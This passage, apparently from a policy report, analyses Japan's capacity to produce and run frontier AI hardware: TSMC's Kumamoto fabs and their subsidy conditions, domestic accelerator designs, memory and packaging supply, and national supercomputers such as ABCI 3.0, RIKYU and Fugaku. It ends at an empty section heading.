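According to Newtalk, METI says TSMC cut the volume to make higher-performance products. That is true but incomplete. A 3-nanometre wafer passes through more steps, and many more of them need EUV lithography, so the same money buys much less capacity. TSMC's 12-nanometre process uses no EUV, its 6-nanometre process uses it for a handful of layers, and its 3-nanometre process uses it for around 20.

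The published figures suggest that the change of process accounts for only part of the fall. The old plan cost $12.2 billion for 48,000 wafers a month, or about $250,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. The new investment is about $17 billion, according to Financial News (2026), which cites the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun. For 6,000 wafers a month, that is $2.8 million per wafer of monthly capacity, 11 times as much. That increase is implausibly high for a change of process alone.

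Tseng and Shih reported that Taiwan's economy ministry, when it approved the change in March 2026, gave the plant's capacity as 15,000 wafers a month. At that volume, $17 billion is $1.1 million per wafer of monthly capacity, between four and five times the old figure. The $17 billion probably pays for the full capacity of 15,000 wafers a month, of which METI has so far approved a first phase of 6,000.

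On this reading, the move to 3 nanometres cut the plan from 48,000 wafers to 15,000, and the decision to build in phases cut it further to 6,000. The second cut is easier to reverse. Newtalk reports that TSMC intends to expand the plant if it receives further support, and that the final capacity will depend on how much Japan pays.

### The subsidy

The money comes from a fund that parliament created in December 2021 by amending a law on 5G networks. A company submits a plan to METI. If METI certifies the plan, NEDO pays up to half of the construction and equipment costs, but only after the company has reported what it has done.

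The fund has almost no room for a larger grant. It holds ¥2.171 trillion, and the maximum grants for the seven projects METI had certified by October 2025 total ¥2.164 trillion. Any extra money for Kumamoto must therefore come from a new budget or another project's allocation. METI has asked for money in the fiscal 2027 budget, but the press reports of the October approval give no new ceiling. If the whole $17 billion (about ¥2.6 trillion) qualified, the half-cost rule would allow a grant of up to ¥1.3 trillion, compared with the ¥732 billion in the original plan.

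The main conditions are as follows:

- **Years of production.** Each plant must keep producing for at least ten years. For the first plant that means until the end of 2034, and for the second until the late 2030s.
- **Changes.** The company needs approval in advance to cut capacity, delay the start or make less advanced chips, according to METI's guidance for applicants.
- **Shortages.** When chips are scarce, JASM must run its machines harder and try to increase output.
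- **Breach.** METI can revoke the certification and demand the money back, as METI's outline of the law explains.

NEDO's grant rules also place the money under Japan's general law on subsidies, which for a set period bars recipients from selling, lending or mortgaging subsidised equipment without approval. TSMC therefore could not simply ship the lithography machines back to Taiwan. TSMC is probably liable for repayment too, because METI's guidance makes an experienced company jointly liable when it applies with one that has never made such chips, and JASM had made none when it applied for either plant.

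These rules do more to keep a factory in Japan than to control what it makes. METI approved a cut from 48,000 wafers a month to 6,000 and a delay of about a year because it wanted the better process. The threat of repayment is also limited, because the original subsidy ceilings for the two plants total about ¥1.2 trillion (roughly $8 billion) and TSMC's annual profit is several times that.

### Who decides where the chips go

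TSMC takes orders from chip designers around the world and decides which of its plants fills each one. The published subsidy conditions don't give the Japanese government the power to direct the Kumamoto plants' output to Japanese customers.

Under both the 2022 and 2024 plans, TSMC will discuss in good faith an increase in supply to Japanese customers if the Japanese government asks. The plans also commit JASM and TSMC to always comply with the law and their contracts, so customers who have already reserved capacity come before a government request. METI leaves trade secrets out of the published plans, so a private understanding on supply is possible, but there is no public evidence of one.

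The duty to increase output would not help much either. Chip companies try to keep their most expensive lines full, so in a shortage the 3-nanometre line would probably have no spare capacity. JASM could also fulfil the duty by making more chips for an American customer.

Japan does have a broader emergency law, passed during the oil crisis of 1973, that lets ministers instruct companies to sell scarce goods to a named buyer. The government used it in 2020 to obtain face masks. Parliament wrote it for shortages of essential goods, and applying it to advanced chips would be a considerable stretch.

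Even if an order had full legal force, the plant could not make a Japanese company's chips without a finished design for TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Each wafer carries one customer's design, printed from masks made for that design, so processors being made for Nvidia could not be turned into a Japanese chip. A design made for Rapidus would not work, since its layout follows a different design kit, and creating a new design would take a year or more. The state might seize processors already in the factory, but they would have to be packaged with high-bandwidth memory to become accelerators.

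### What Japan gains from the location

The Kumamoto plants bring Japan skilled workers and suppliers. Under the 2024 plan, the second plant would employ about 1,700 people, about 1,200 of them hired locally. By November 2024, 86 companies had announced plans to move to Kumamoto or expand there. Chip output in Kyushu has risen by 60 percent, but local companies have won only a limited share of the spending (Wang, 2026, *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion*). TSMC is also expanding its packaging and chip-design work in Japan (Wang, 2026, *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push*).

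The plants' engineers may matter most to Japan's latent capacity. Engineers who have run a 3-nanometre line for several years know things Rapidus's engineers are still trying to learn, and some of them will change employers. They could not legally take TSMC's process with them, but their general experience with yields and EUV machines would be valuable at another chip factory.

The location also spreads physical risk, since a war or blockade around Taiwan would not in itself stop a factory in Kyushu. But Kumamoto has its own risks. A magnitude 7 earthquake struck the prefecture on 28 July 2026 and interrupted work at both sites. Chen reported in *TSMC: JASM utilities back to normal* (2026) that by the next day the first plant's utilities were running normally and construction of the second had resumed, but engineers were still inspecting and recalibrating the equipment. Chipmaking machines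 position patterns to within a few nanometres, and a jolt can misalign the machines without visible damage.

On 3 August Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the earthquake had slightly delayed the second plant, according to 三立新聞網's *台積JASM二廠興建受大震影響？* (2026). METI approved the December 2028 date more than two months later, so that date presumably allows for the delay. The interruption seems mild compared with the one in 2016, when earthquakes in the same area stopped wafer processing at Sony's nearby image-sensor factory for more than a month.

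### What the plant needs from Taiwan

JASM plans to buy its wafers mainly from Japanese suppliers and at least half of its indirect materials from companies in Japan, and to keep sufficient stocks of materials and parts. It depends on Taiwan mostly for knowledge and people. About 500 of the second plant's 1,700 staff are to come from Taiwan, compared with 300 at the first plant. METI's plan also commits TSMC to supporting JASM for as long as the certification lasts.

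As part of that support, TSMC develops the software that runs the equipment and supplies the design kits that customers use. It also makes most of its masks in Taiwan. TSMC owns the process, but changes to it also need the Taiwanese government's consent, as the approval of March 2026 showed.

If a crisis cut Kumamoto off from TSMC's headquarters, the first plant could probably keep making its older chips for some time with local staff and materials. The 3-nanometre line would be harder to sustain. Its staff could repeat existing recipes on designs they already had masks for, as long as spare parts lasted and the Taiwanese engineers stayed. A new Japanese accelerator would need new masks and help from TSMC's design teams, both of which a crisis in Taiwan would interrupt.

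## From finished wafers to AI accelerators

Before a processor chip can train a model, someone has to design it for AI, manufacture it, test it, join it to high-bandwidth memory and write the software that training programs need. Japanese companies lead the world in several materials and machines used in this work, but none sells a competitive training chip.

### How many processors one factory could supply

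The largest chip that a lithography scanner can print measures about 830 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 chips of 800 square millimetres, not counting the incomplete ones at the edge. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use two chips of roughly this size, so for a similar design:

accelerators per month = wafers per month × 60 × yield ÷ 2

Rapidus and TSMC's second Kumamoto plant both plan to start with 6,000 wafers a month. The last column of the table shows how long one plant would take to supply 150,000 accelerators that match Blackwell's speed, about the number needed to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.

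| Yield | Working processors per month | Accelerators per month | Time to supply 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36,000 | 18,000 | 8 months |
| 50% | 180,000 | 90,000 | 7 weeks |

Either plant could therefore supply enough silicon for a frontier-scale cluster within a year, even if nine chips in ten failed. At these yields, the other steps would limit output.

For Rapidus, even a 10 percent yield may be optimistic at first. The company's initial target is 50 percent, but it has not disclosed the chip size this assumes, and yield falls steeply as chips get larger. If defects land at random and half of all 100-square-millimetre chips work, only 0.5⁸, or 0.4 percent, of 800-square-millimetre chips will work, enough for about 700 accelerators a month. Designers can recover much of this loss by switching off faulty parts of a chip or by building the accelerator from smaller chips. TSMC has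 made 3-nanometre chips for years, so Kumamoto should be much closer to the 50 percent row.

### Which Japanese designs can train large models

Most Japanese AI chips are for inference, which means running a finished model. Training demands more of the hardware. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with one or two for inference, and thousands of chips must exchange their corrections to the model at every step.

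| Chip | Owner | Made for | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| MN-Core 2 | Preferred Networks | Training and inference | Since 2024 |
| MN-Core L1100 and L1400 | Preferred Networks | Inference | 2027 |
| Next large MN-Core | Preferred Networks | Training and inference | No date |
| Monaka | Fujitsu | General computing | 2027 |
| AI accelerator for Monaka | Fujitsu | Inference | About 2029 or later |
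| IPU | Graphcore (SoftBank) | Training and inference | Already sold |
| Server processors | Ampere (SoftBank) | General computing, inference | Already sold |

Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, has the strongest claim to a Japanese training chip with its MN-Core series. Two of its engineers, Nakamura and Kawata (2026), explain the design in *The Making of AI Chips*. An ordinary processor uses much of its area for circuits that schedule instructions and keep copies of data nearby. Preferred Networks removed most of these circuits and used the space for arithmetic. The compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, plans every movement of data in advance, and a single instruction drives 1,024 arithmetic blocks at once. This saves a great deal of power, and a supercomputer built with the first MN-Core topped the Green500 ranking of energy efficiency three times in 2020 and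 2021.

MN-Core 2 is nevertheless far too slow for the frontier. The engineers' figures imply a peak of about 3.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 40 percent of an H100. Even at the same utilisation, a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need more than 900,000 of them. TSMC makes the chip on its old 7-nanometre process, and its memory is slow. Preferred Networks' next chips, the L series, will have 50 times the memory bandwidth, according to the company's *PFN Starts Joint Research with Toyota’s Frontier Research Center* (2026), but they are for inference. The L series has also slipped from 2026 to 2027, and the roadmap gives no launch date for the next training chip. Samsung and Rapidus could both manufacture future designs. Preferred Networks ordered a 2-nanometre chip from Samsung, with high-bandwidth memory and packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry to build 2nm processors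 with HBM for Japanese AI firm*. It also has a basic agreement for Rapidus to make a new MN-Core for the cloud company Sakura Internet.

Fujitsu's Monaka is a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs a server. It has 144 cores and uses ordinary memory, according to ServeTheHome's *Fujitsu’s Arm-based Monaka Data Center CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Its core count, vector width and clock speed imply about 2.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 16-bit vector arithmetic, or 3 percent of an H100's throughput. Fujitsu doesn't intend Monaka for training. In a presentation to METI, the company proposed to provide AI training on other companies' GPUs. The next version, Monaka-X, will have a fast link to Nvidia's accelerators.

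Fujitsu is also developing an accelerator for use alongside its CPUs, with up to ¥58.5 billion from NEDO. IBM Japan is receiving up to ¥17.5 billion for another, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026). Both companies are expected to have Rapidus manufacture their chips. According to NEDO's project descriptions, both designs include high-bandwidth memory but are intended for inference. NEDO's other AI chip projects are for robots, cars and mobile-phone networks.

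This is a sensible commercial choice, because Nvidia dominates training and many customers want inference that uses less power. The work also has some value for latent capacity, because engineers who have connected a large processor to high-bandwidth memory have solved part of the problem of building a training chip. They would still have to add memory and the links between thousands of chips.

SoftBank's chip companies add less to Japan's capacity to produce AI accelerators than their reputations suggest. Arm, which is British, licenses processor designs to other companies. *Arm unleashes new agentic AI designs* (Takahashi, 2026) describes Arm's latest products as CPUs and graphics processors for devices, robots and data centres. Nvidia uses Arm's technology in the CPUs that accompany its accelerators, but designs the accelerators itself. Ampere, an American company, makes server CPUs, which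 SoftBank (2026) has tested for running small AI models.

Graphcore, also British, is the exception. Its IPU can train models and has 1,472 small processors, each with its own memory. But the chip never became competitive with Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Softbank takes over AI processor designer Graphcore*. SoftBank bought the company in 2024, and Peddie reports in *Graphcore’s IPU doing well at SoftBank* that it then put Graphcore's engineers to work on Izanagi, a new chip for SoftBank's data centres. Izanagi could give a Japanese company a modern accelerator design, but much of the expertise would still be in Britain.

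### High-bandwidth memory

To make high-bandwidth memory, a manufacturer thins DRAM chips (a computer's ordinary working memory), stacks eight or more of them and connects them with thousands of vertical wires through the silicon. Only three companies do this at scale. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung had 50 and 33 percent of the market and the American company Micron had 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. Japan's last large DRAM maker, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it the next year.

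Elpida's old plant in Hiroshima now makes some of Micron's most advanced DRAM. METI has certified three plans for the plant since 2022, each for 40,000 wafers a month. The plans cover successive generations of memory, which may replace one another, so the total could be well below 120,000. The newest plan involves about ¥1.5 trillion of investment, of which the state will pay up to ¥500 billion, with first shipment planned for June to August 2028.

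That date looks doubtful for the new building. Micron started construction in July 2026 and will begin installing equipment in the second half of 2028, according to the company's announcement in I-Connect007. DRAM wafers take months to process, so the building is unlikely to produce large volumes before 2029.

Hiroshima could supply enough DRAM chips for a Japanese accelerator. A Blackwell-type accelerator carries eight memory stacks, so 90,000 accelerators a month would need 720,000 stacks. If each stack contains 12 chips of about 120 square millimetres, and 70 percent of the chips work, making them would take about 23,000 DRAM wafers a month, a little over half the capacity in one of the three plans.

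But Micron does not assemble the chips into finished stacks in Hiroshima. Fortune (2025) reported that the company does design and process development in the United States, makes memory wafers in Japan, and packages and tests the stacks in Taiwan. According to TrendForce's *Inside Micron’s $1 Trillion Market Cap Leap* (2026), a packaging plant in Singapore should start contributing in 2027, and Micron plans to add packaging in the United States later. None of these packaging sites is in Japan, but the country does have some of the knowledge, since METI has funded research on future high-bandwidth memory at Micron's Japanese subsidiary, including work on finer vertical wires.

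Micron can fill only half to two-thirds of its orders for high-bandwidth memory and has sold its entire 2026 output under multi-year contracts, according to The Next Web's *Micron breaks ground on $9bn Hiroshima expansion to chase AI memory demand* (2026). The subsidy requires at least ten years of production in Hiroshima but, as with TSMC, this does not give Japanese customers first claim on the output.

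### Packaging and testing

Advanced packaging joins the processors and memory stacks on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board. TSMC does this in large volumes with silicon interposers. Rapidus is developing its own methods in a clean room at Seiko Epson's plant in Chitose, near its chip factory. It began installing equipment for a pilot line there in April 2025 and announced a year later that the line was in full operation.

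Rapidus hopes to gain an advantage by making interposers on square panels, 600 millimetres across, instead of round wafers. Large rectangular interposers fit badly on a round wafer. A 300-millimetre wafer holds four of the largest interposers Rapidus plans to make, while a panel holds 49, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Scales Up Advanced Packaging* (2026). At that size, making 90,000 accelerators a month would take fewer than 2,000 panels or more than 22,000 wafers.

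Rapidus's interposers will be smaller than TSMC's. Its roadmap starts at 3,320 square millimetres, four times the area of the largest printable chip, and reaches eight times that chip's area around 2030. TSMC plans to reach 14 times in 2028. But the two large processors and eight memory stacks in a Blackwell-type accelerator cover only about 2,600 square millimetres, so even Rapidus's first planned interposer would be large enough for one.

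The greater difficulty is making panels reliably. DIGITIMES reported that Rapidus builds the wiring on glass, which can crack or warp, and has hired former engineers from Sharp and other Japanese display makers who know how to handle it. METI's plan for fiscal 2026 provides up to ¥117.4 billion for packaging research. Under it, Rapidus is still checking its manufacturing processes and only beginning to build a line for developing multi-layer interposers. The company aims to mass-produce glass interposers in 2028.

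Testing before assembly matters because one bad part can ruin a whole package. For an accelerator with two processors and eight memory stacks, if 1 percent of the parts that pass the tests are faulty, about 90 percent of packages will contain only good parts. If 5 percent are faulty, only about 60 percent will, and each failed package may waste good memory that was hard to obtain. Rapidus is therefore developing tests for both whole wafers and individual chips. Japan also has a strong supplier in Advantest, one of the two leading makers of chip-testing machines.

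TSMC is expanding its packaging work in Japan, where it has had a research centre in Tsukuba, near Tokyo, since 2022. But the published plans for Kumamoto cover only wafer production. Unless TSMC also builds a large packaging line in Japan, most Kumamoto processors meant for accelerators will have to go abroad for packaging, probably to Taiwan. In an emergency, Rapidus might try to package them, but this would be slow. Engineers design the processor, interposer and memory connections together, so moving to another company's process would mean redoing part of that work.

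### Software

Developers write most AI programs in general frameworks such as PyTorch, and each accelerator needs software that turns those programs into efficient instructions. Nvidia has been building such software for about 20 years, while a new chip starts with very little of it.

Nakamura and Kawata report that the compiler at Preferred Networks sometimes fails to find a workable schedule for a program, so engineers have to fix the compiler, add hints or rewrite the program. They then enter the operations that still fail into a large spreadsheet and divide them among teams. Bugs are hard to find because a model may appear to work despite a fault in the underlying hardware or software, and reproducing a single bug can take a day. Preferred Networks has ported language-model training to its chips in this way, which is more than most new chip companies achieve. But it has not shown a run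 on tens of thousands of chips, where failures and network delays cause further problems.

Companies other than Nvidia have solved these problems. Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPU chips. But Google had advantages that a Japanese project would lack, including years of work on the chips and thousands of engineers using them every day.

A government in a hurry could make the task smaller by making only one type of model train well, whereas Preferred Networks has to support whatever programs its customers bring. Engineers could then write most of the important operations by hand. They would still have to debug the whole system at full scale, which they could not start until they had many working accelerators.

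### Materials and equipment

Japan is much stronger at supplying other countries' chip factories. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO make about half of the world's silicon wafers. By common industry estimates, Japanese companies make around 90 percent of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, and Tokyo Electron sells a similar share of the machines that apply it. Lasertec makes machines that inspect EUV masks. In packaging, Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the insulating film in the boards beneath advanced processors.

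These suppliers make it easier to run a chip factory in Japan. Tokyo Electron and the photoresist maker Tokyo Ohka Kogyo have been expanding in Kumamoto, and Dai Nippon Printing, which makes masks, is a subcontractor on Rapidus's research. But Rapidus still needs foreign machines, including scanners from ASML and equipment from the American company Lam Research for plating packaging panels.

The suppliers also give Japan bargaining power. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix would struggle to make advanced chips for long without Japanese materials, and qualifying a new supplier can take years because a slight change in a chemical may lower yields. A government that threatened to cut Japan off from accelerators would have to consider what Japan might withhold in return.

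Japan's dispute with South Korea shows the limits of this power. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea. Korean chipmakers drew on their stocks, found other sources and kept their factories running, while their government paid for domestic alternatives. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. A complete embargo would do more damage, but it would also deprive Japanese companies of their largest customers and encourage those customers to replace them permanently.

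Japan also cannot easily turn its strong position in materials into accelerators of its own. Photoresist is useful only to a factory that already has a working process, and knowing how to make it doesn't help a company design a processor or stack memory. The bargaining power Japan gets from its materials helps only while someone else has accelerators to sell. If a war stopped production in Taiwan, Japan could not obtain the chips by withholding chemicals.

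## Computers already running in Japan and the electricity for more

Japan's AI computers run on imported accelerators, nearly all of them Nvidia's. The six main public machines are together equivalent to about 15,600 H100s. The subsidised commercial clusters of known size bring the total to a little over 30,000, or about 2 percent of Colossus 2, the data centre in Memphis. The next big increase in capacity should come in June 2028, when the state-backed company Noetra plans to start a cluster with at least 30 times the 8-bit speed of today's largest public machine, according to IDC's *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026).

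### The public machines

Counting each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips as 2.5 H100s, the main public machines compare as follows:

| Machine | Owner | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | In full operation since | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | AIST | 6,128 H200 | 6,100 | January 2025 | Public research, universities, companies |
| RIKYU | RIKEN | 1,600 Blackwell | 4,000 | October 2026 | RIKEN staff and two national science programmes |
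| ABCI-Q | AIST | 2,020 H100 | 2,000 | 2025 | Quantum computing research |
| ROQUO | RIKEN | 540 Blackwell | 1,350 | June 2026 | Quantum computing research |
| Miyabi | Universities of Tokyo and Tsukuba | 1,120 GH200 | 1,100 | January 2025 | Academic research |
| TSUBAME 4.0 | Institute of Science Tokyo | 960 H100 | 960 | April 2024 | Academic research, some companies |

AIST, the national institute of industrial science, runs ABCI 3.0 in Kashiwa, near Tokyo, with money from METI. Takano, Takizawa and colleagues (2024), in *ABCI 3.0*, describe 766 servers with eight H200s each. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but nearly twice the memory. Any half of the servers can exchange data with the other half at full speed, so a single training run could in principle use the whole machine.

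The building that houses ABCI 3.0 has 6 megawatts of electrical capacity and 5.2 megawatts of cooling. The computer drew about 3.6 megawatts in the benchmark run listed by TOP500, the ranking of the world's fastest computers, so AIST could perhaps add only a couple of thousand H100-equivalents before it needed a new site.

AIST bought ABCI-Q, in Tsukuba, to simulate quantum computers and to work alongside real ones. ROQUO serves the same purpose in Kobe for RIKEN, the national research institute for the natural sciences. ROQUO has 135 servers with four Blackwell GPUs each (RIKEN, 2026). Both machines could train language models because they contain ordinary Nvidia accelerators, but the quantum projects have priority.

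RIKYU is the newest and most AI-focused of the six. RIKEN built it to develop foundation models for science, which are large models trained on scientific data and adapted to many tasks. RIKEN (2026) planned to put it into full operation in July 2026, but production use began on 14 October. According to RIKEN, only its own members and participants in two government programmes for AI in science may use the machine, at ¥300 per GPU-hour before tax. That is about $2 an hour for a chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100, well below the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume.

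Besides training, RIKYU runs open language models around the clock for researchers to query and hosts AI agents that work without a time limit, according to slides by 山本 (2026), *スーパーコンピュータ 「理究（RIKYU）」／「ROQUO」について*. A project that needed all 1,600 GPUs would have to switch these services off.

The university machines mostly serve many small projects. Researchers apply through national schemes that pool the computers of 14 institutions, and a committee judges each proposal. In June 2026 the operators opened a faster, paid route for certain government-funded projects, which can start within a week and need not publish their results, according to RIST's *「HPCI特定研究有償課題」ご紹介* (2026). The route adds no machines, and the education ministry considered the pool overstretched before it opened.

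MEXT's *AI for Science に不可欠な計算基盤の環境整備* (2026) sets out a ¥7.6 billion scheme to fund two or three new clusters of about 500 GPUs each. The ministry then chose four universities, Hokkaido, Tsukuba, Tokyo and Kyushu, which agreed in June 2026 to share their experience of running such machines, according to Kyushu University's *「AI for Scienceに不可欠な計算資源の戦略的増強」事業の採択および4大学による覚書締結について*. The original budget comes to less than ¥2 billion for each of the four universities, so the clusters may well be smaller than 500 GPUs unless the ministry added money. RIKEN has also begun procuring a second RIKYU, according to a 17 November 2026 notice on HPCwire Japan.

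### Why Fugaku is a poor machine for language models

Fugaku, in Kobe, was the world's fastest computer from 2020 to 2022. RIKEN and Fujitsu designed it to simulate things like weather, materials and earthquakes. It has 158,976 processors and no separate accelerators.

Each of Fugaku's processors, Fujitsu's A64FX, peaks at about 1.35 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 is 73 times as fast, mainly because it has special circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers, the operation that dominates language-model training. At peak speed, Fugaku equals about 2,200 H100s, but it draws around 30 megawatts, roughly ten times as much as they would.

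In practice the gap is wider, because the A64FX does not support bfloat16, the 16-bit format most developers use for training. Bfloat16 gives up precision to represent very large and very small numbers. Fugaku's 16-bit format has a much smaller range, so the tiny corrections that training produces can round to zero. Engineers can work around this, or use 32-bit numbers at half the peak speed.

Memory is another obstacle, because each Fugaku processor has only 32 gigabytes. Training a 13-billion-parameter model takes 208 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, so engineers must split even this small model across at least seven processors, which then spend much of their time exchanging data. One ABCI 3.0 server has more than a terabyte of accelerator memory and could hold the whole model.

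A group of Japanese universities and companies, including RIKEN and Fujitsu, nevertheless trained a model of that size, Fugaku-LLM, and released it in May 2024. They used 13,824 of the machine's processors, about 9 percent, and trained the model from scratch on roughly 380 billion tokens, most of them Japanese. To make this practical, they rewrote the matrix multiplication software to run six times as fast and tripled the speed of communication between processors. The model scored 5.5 out of 10 on a Japanese conversation benchmark, the best result at the time for an open model that a Japanese team had trained on its own data.

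The experiment showed that a Japanese team could run a long training job across thousands of processors and fix slow software. It also showed that Fugaku provides little training compute for the effort. The run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, which ABCI 3.0 could perform in about four hours at 35 percent utilisation.

In RIKEN's comparison of its two machines, 山本 gives RIKYU's 8-bit speed as 7.23 times Fugaku's and its 64-bit speed, which matters for simulation, as about an eighth of Fugaku's. The first ratio seems to compare RIKYU's 8-bit peak with Fugaku's 16-bit peak. RIKYU's figure also appears to include a doubling that Nvidia's chips achieve only when half the numbers in a matrix are zero. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, RIKYU's peak is less than twice Fugaku's. But RIKYU can use bfloat16 and needs far less communication, so its lead in real training would be much larger.

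Fugaku has been out of service since 14 November 2026, when RIKEN shut it down after a break-in. The intruder entered through a public web page showing the machine's status and reached the internal network behind it. RIKEN later found that the intruder had taken 430 keys and other credentials that users had stored to connect to other supercomputers and clouds, 233 of them without a passphrase. RIKEN will restart Fugaku only after separating its public pages from the management network and rebuilding servers, and has given no date, according to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026).

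The loss of Fugaku barely affects Japan's capacity to train language models. The break-in is more worrying for the shared GPU machines. Thousands of researchers at many institutions connect to Japan's public computers, and one careless user or exposed page can give an intruder access to the rest. A government that wanted to train a sensitive model would probably have to disconnect a machine from the shared network first.

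### FugakuNEXT

Fugaku's successor, FugakuNEXT, will be much better at AI. RIKEN chose Fujitsu to design the overall system and its CPUs, called Monaka-X, and Nvidia to design the GPU part. FugakuNEXT will be the first Japanese flagship supercomputer to use GPUs and is planned to start operating around 2030, according to StorageNewsletter's *Riken Launches International Initiative with Fujitsu and Nvidia for “FugakuNEXT” Development*.

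RIKEN's 2025 targets are for a machine with at least 3,400 servers and 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, drawing no more than about 40 megawatts. That is equivalent to roughly 150,000 H100s, or ten times the combined computing power of the public machines in the table. The machine would be large for an AI computer by 2026 standards but probably modest by those of 2030, as Colossus 2 already has ten times as much computing power.

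FugakuNEXT will also have to serve the researchers who now use Fugaku, many of whom run simulations. Japan will still depend on foreign chips. Fujitsu's processors will be Japanese designs, but Nvidia's chips will provide almost all of the machine's AI speed.

### How AIST allots time on ABCI

ABCI 3.0 users buy points and spend them on computing time. According to ABCI's price list, a point cost ¥220 in fiscal 2024, and one server with eight GPUs used 7.5 points an hour in the ordinary queue or 270 points a day by reservation. That comes to about ¥206 per GPU-hour in the queue and ¥309 by reservation.

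A job may use up to 128 servers for up to a week, according to ABCI's *Job Execution*. Those servers have 1,024 GPUs, a sixth of the machine's total. A training run that needs more than a week has to save its state, stop and queue again, with no guarantee of when it will restart.

Reserving servers lets users skip the queue but limits them to smaller jobs. AIST normally lets users reserve a combined 640 servers at once. In October 2025 it cut this to 96 because the machine was congested, according to ABCI's *Notice Regarding Changes to the Number of Reservation Nodes* (2025). The limit in the user guide is now 64, with no more than 32 for any one group, and a single reservation is capped at 5,376 server-hours, or 32 servers for a week. In a sample status report from February 2026, none of the 766 servers was vacant.

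Takano and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ABCI should concentrate on ambitious national projects because commercial clouds were growing, and that AIST would relax its limits on large jobs. But demand then exceeded the forecast, mostly because of public-sector use, and AIST began rationing points in August 2025, according to ABCI (2025). AIST stopped selling points on 30 September and referred users to Japanese commercial clouds.

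The same thing happened in 2026. AIST opened the year's service to existing groups on 30 April and accepted applications from new ones from 30 June. By 30 October it had announced the end of sales for the year, according to ABCI (2026). A new developer therefore had about four months to apply.

The Frontier AI Development Support Program, which AIST announced for fiscal 2026, is for users who reserve at least 32 servers for 90 days or more between July and the following March. They pay 229.5 points per server per day, a 15 percent discount, according to ABCI's *Advance Notice* (2026). AIST warned that it would not compensate them if it had to cap ABCI's power. The minimum reservation provides 256 GPUs, which is modest for a "frontier" project given that OpenAI used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

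### Giving one project the whole machine

Money would not be the main difficulty. Using all 766 servers for 90 days would cost about ¥3.5 billion ($23 million) at the discounted rate and the fiscal 2024 price, a tiny fraction of what the state has paid Rapidus.

AIST's rules are a bigger obstacle, though it can change them. Under the fiscal 2024 terms, for example, a group could hold no more than 600,000 points at a time. A group running on the whole machine at the discounted rate would use those up in three and a half days. AIST can also waive fees for projects it approves. It used to let selected teams run on all of the first ABCI for up to a day, so there is a precedent for allocating the whole machine.

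The main obstacle is AIST's commitments to the machine's other users. AIST has sold them points, and many are public institutes whose research depends on the machine. If AIST withdrew their access mid-year, it would have to break those commitments or find them equivalent computing elsewhere, when the university computers are also full.

Reassigning the machine at the end of the fiscal year would be less disruptive. Points expire on 30 March, and in 2026 the new service did not open until the end of April. AIST could decline to sell points for the next year and give the machine to one project from the start. Because AIST is a state body and METI sets its goals, this would probably require an administrative decision but no new law. Japan could have ABCI 3.0 working on a single model within months, or within weeks if ministers accepted the disruption. Combining it with the other public machines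 would be much harder because they are in different cities.

### The clouds that METI subsidises

Japanese companies have only about 30 percent of the domestic market for basic cloud services, which METI treats as a security problem. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets the government support the supply of goods the country depends on, and the government added cloud services to the list of those goods that December. NEDO usually pays up to half the cost of the GPUs and related equipment, under the same kind of certified plan as for the Kumamoto plants. The main funding round, in spring 2024, had a budget of ¥116.6 billion and a target of 60 exaflops (6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s) by the end of 2027, or about 60,000 H100-equivalents if METI counts in 16-bit arithmetic.

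| Company | Maximum subsidy, 2023 and 2024 | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | ¥57 billion | First 2,000 H100s completed in 2024; 10,000 GPUs planned by the end of 2027 |
| SoftBank Corp. | ¥47 billion | More than 10,000 GPUs in July 2025 |
| KDDI | ¥10 billion | Blackwell systems at Sakai since January 2026 |
| Highreso | ¥8 billion | Several smaller sites |
| Rutilea | ¥2.5 billion | One site in Fukushima |
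| GMO Internet | ¥2 billion | 768 H200s |

SoftBank Corp., the group's Japanese telecoms company, has the most computing power. It started with about 2,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2023, then added some 4,000 H100s in 2024 and more than 4,000 Blackwells in 2025. The company put their combined speed at 13.7 exaflops, equivalent to about 13,800 H100s. The Blackwell cluster alone outperforms ABCI 3.0, so the most powerful single AI computer of known size in Japan belongs to a private company. SoftBank uses part of this capacity to train its own language models and sells the rest.

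Sakura Internet has its main site at Ishikari in Hokkaido, where the cold air reduces the cost of cooling. It rents out GPU servers and has added newer chips to its first 2,000. It also built SAKURAONE, a cluster of 800 H100s. *SAKURAONE* (2025) presents the cluster as an example of private investment in a field where Japan has relied on public institutes. KDDI, a telecoms company, put its machines in part of a former Sharp display factory at Sakai, near Osaka.

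The subsidies give the state influence over what companies build but no obvious way to take over the finished computers. As with the chip factories, METI can reclaim its money if a company abandons its plan, but the published terms do not let it assign the GPUs to a national project. Normally it wouldn't need to, because it could rent them like any other customer. Renting might be harder in a crisis, because the companies would have contracts with other customers and SoftBank would want its GPUs for its own models.

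### American data centres in Japan

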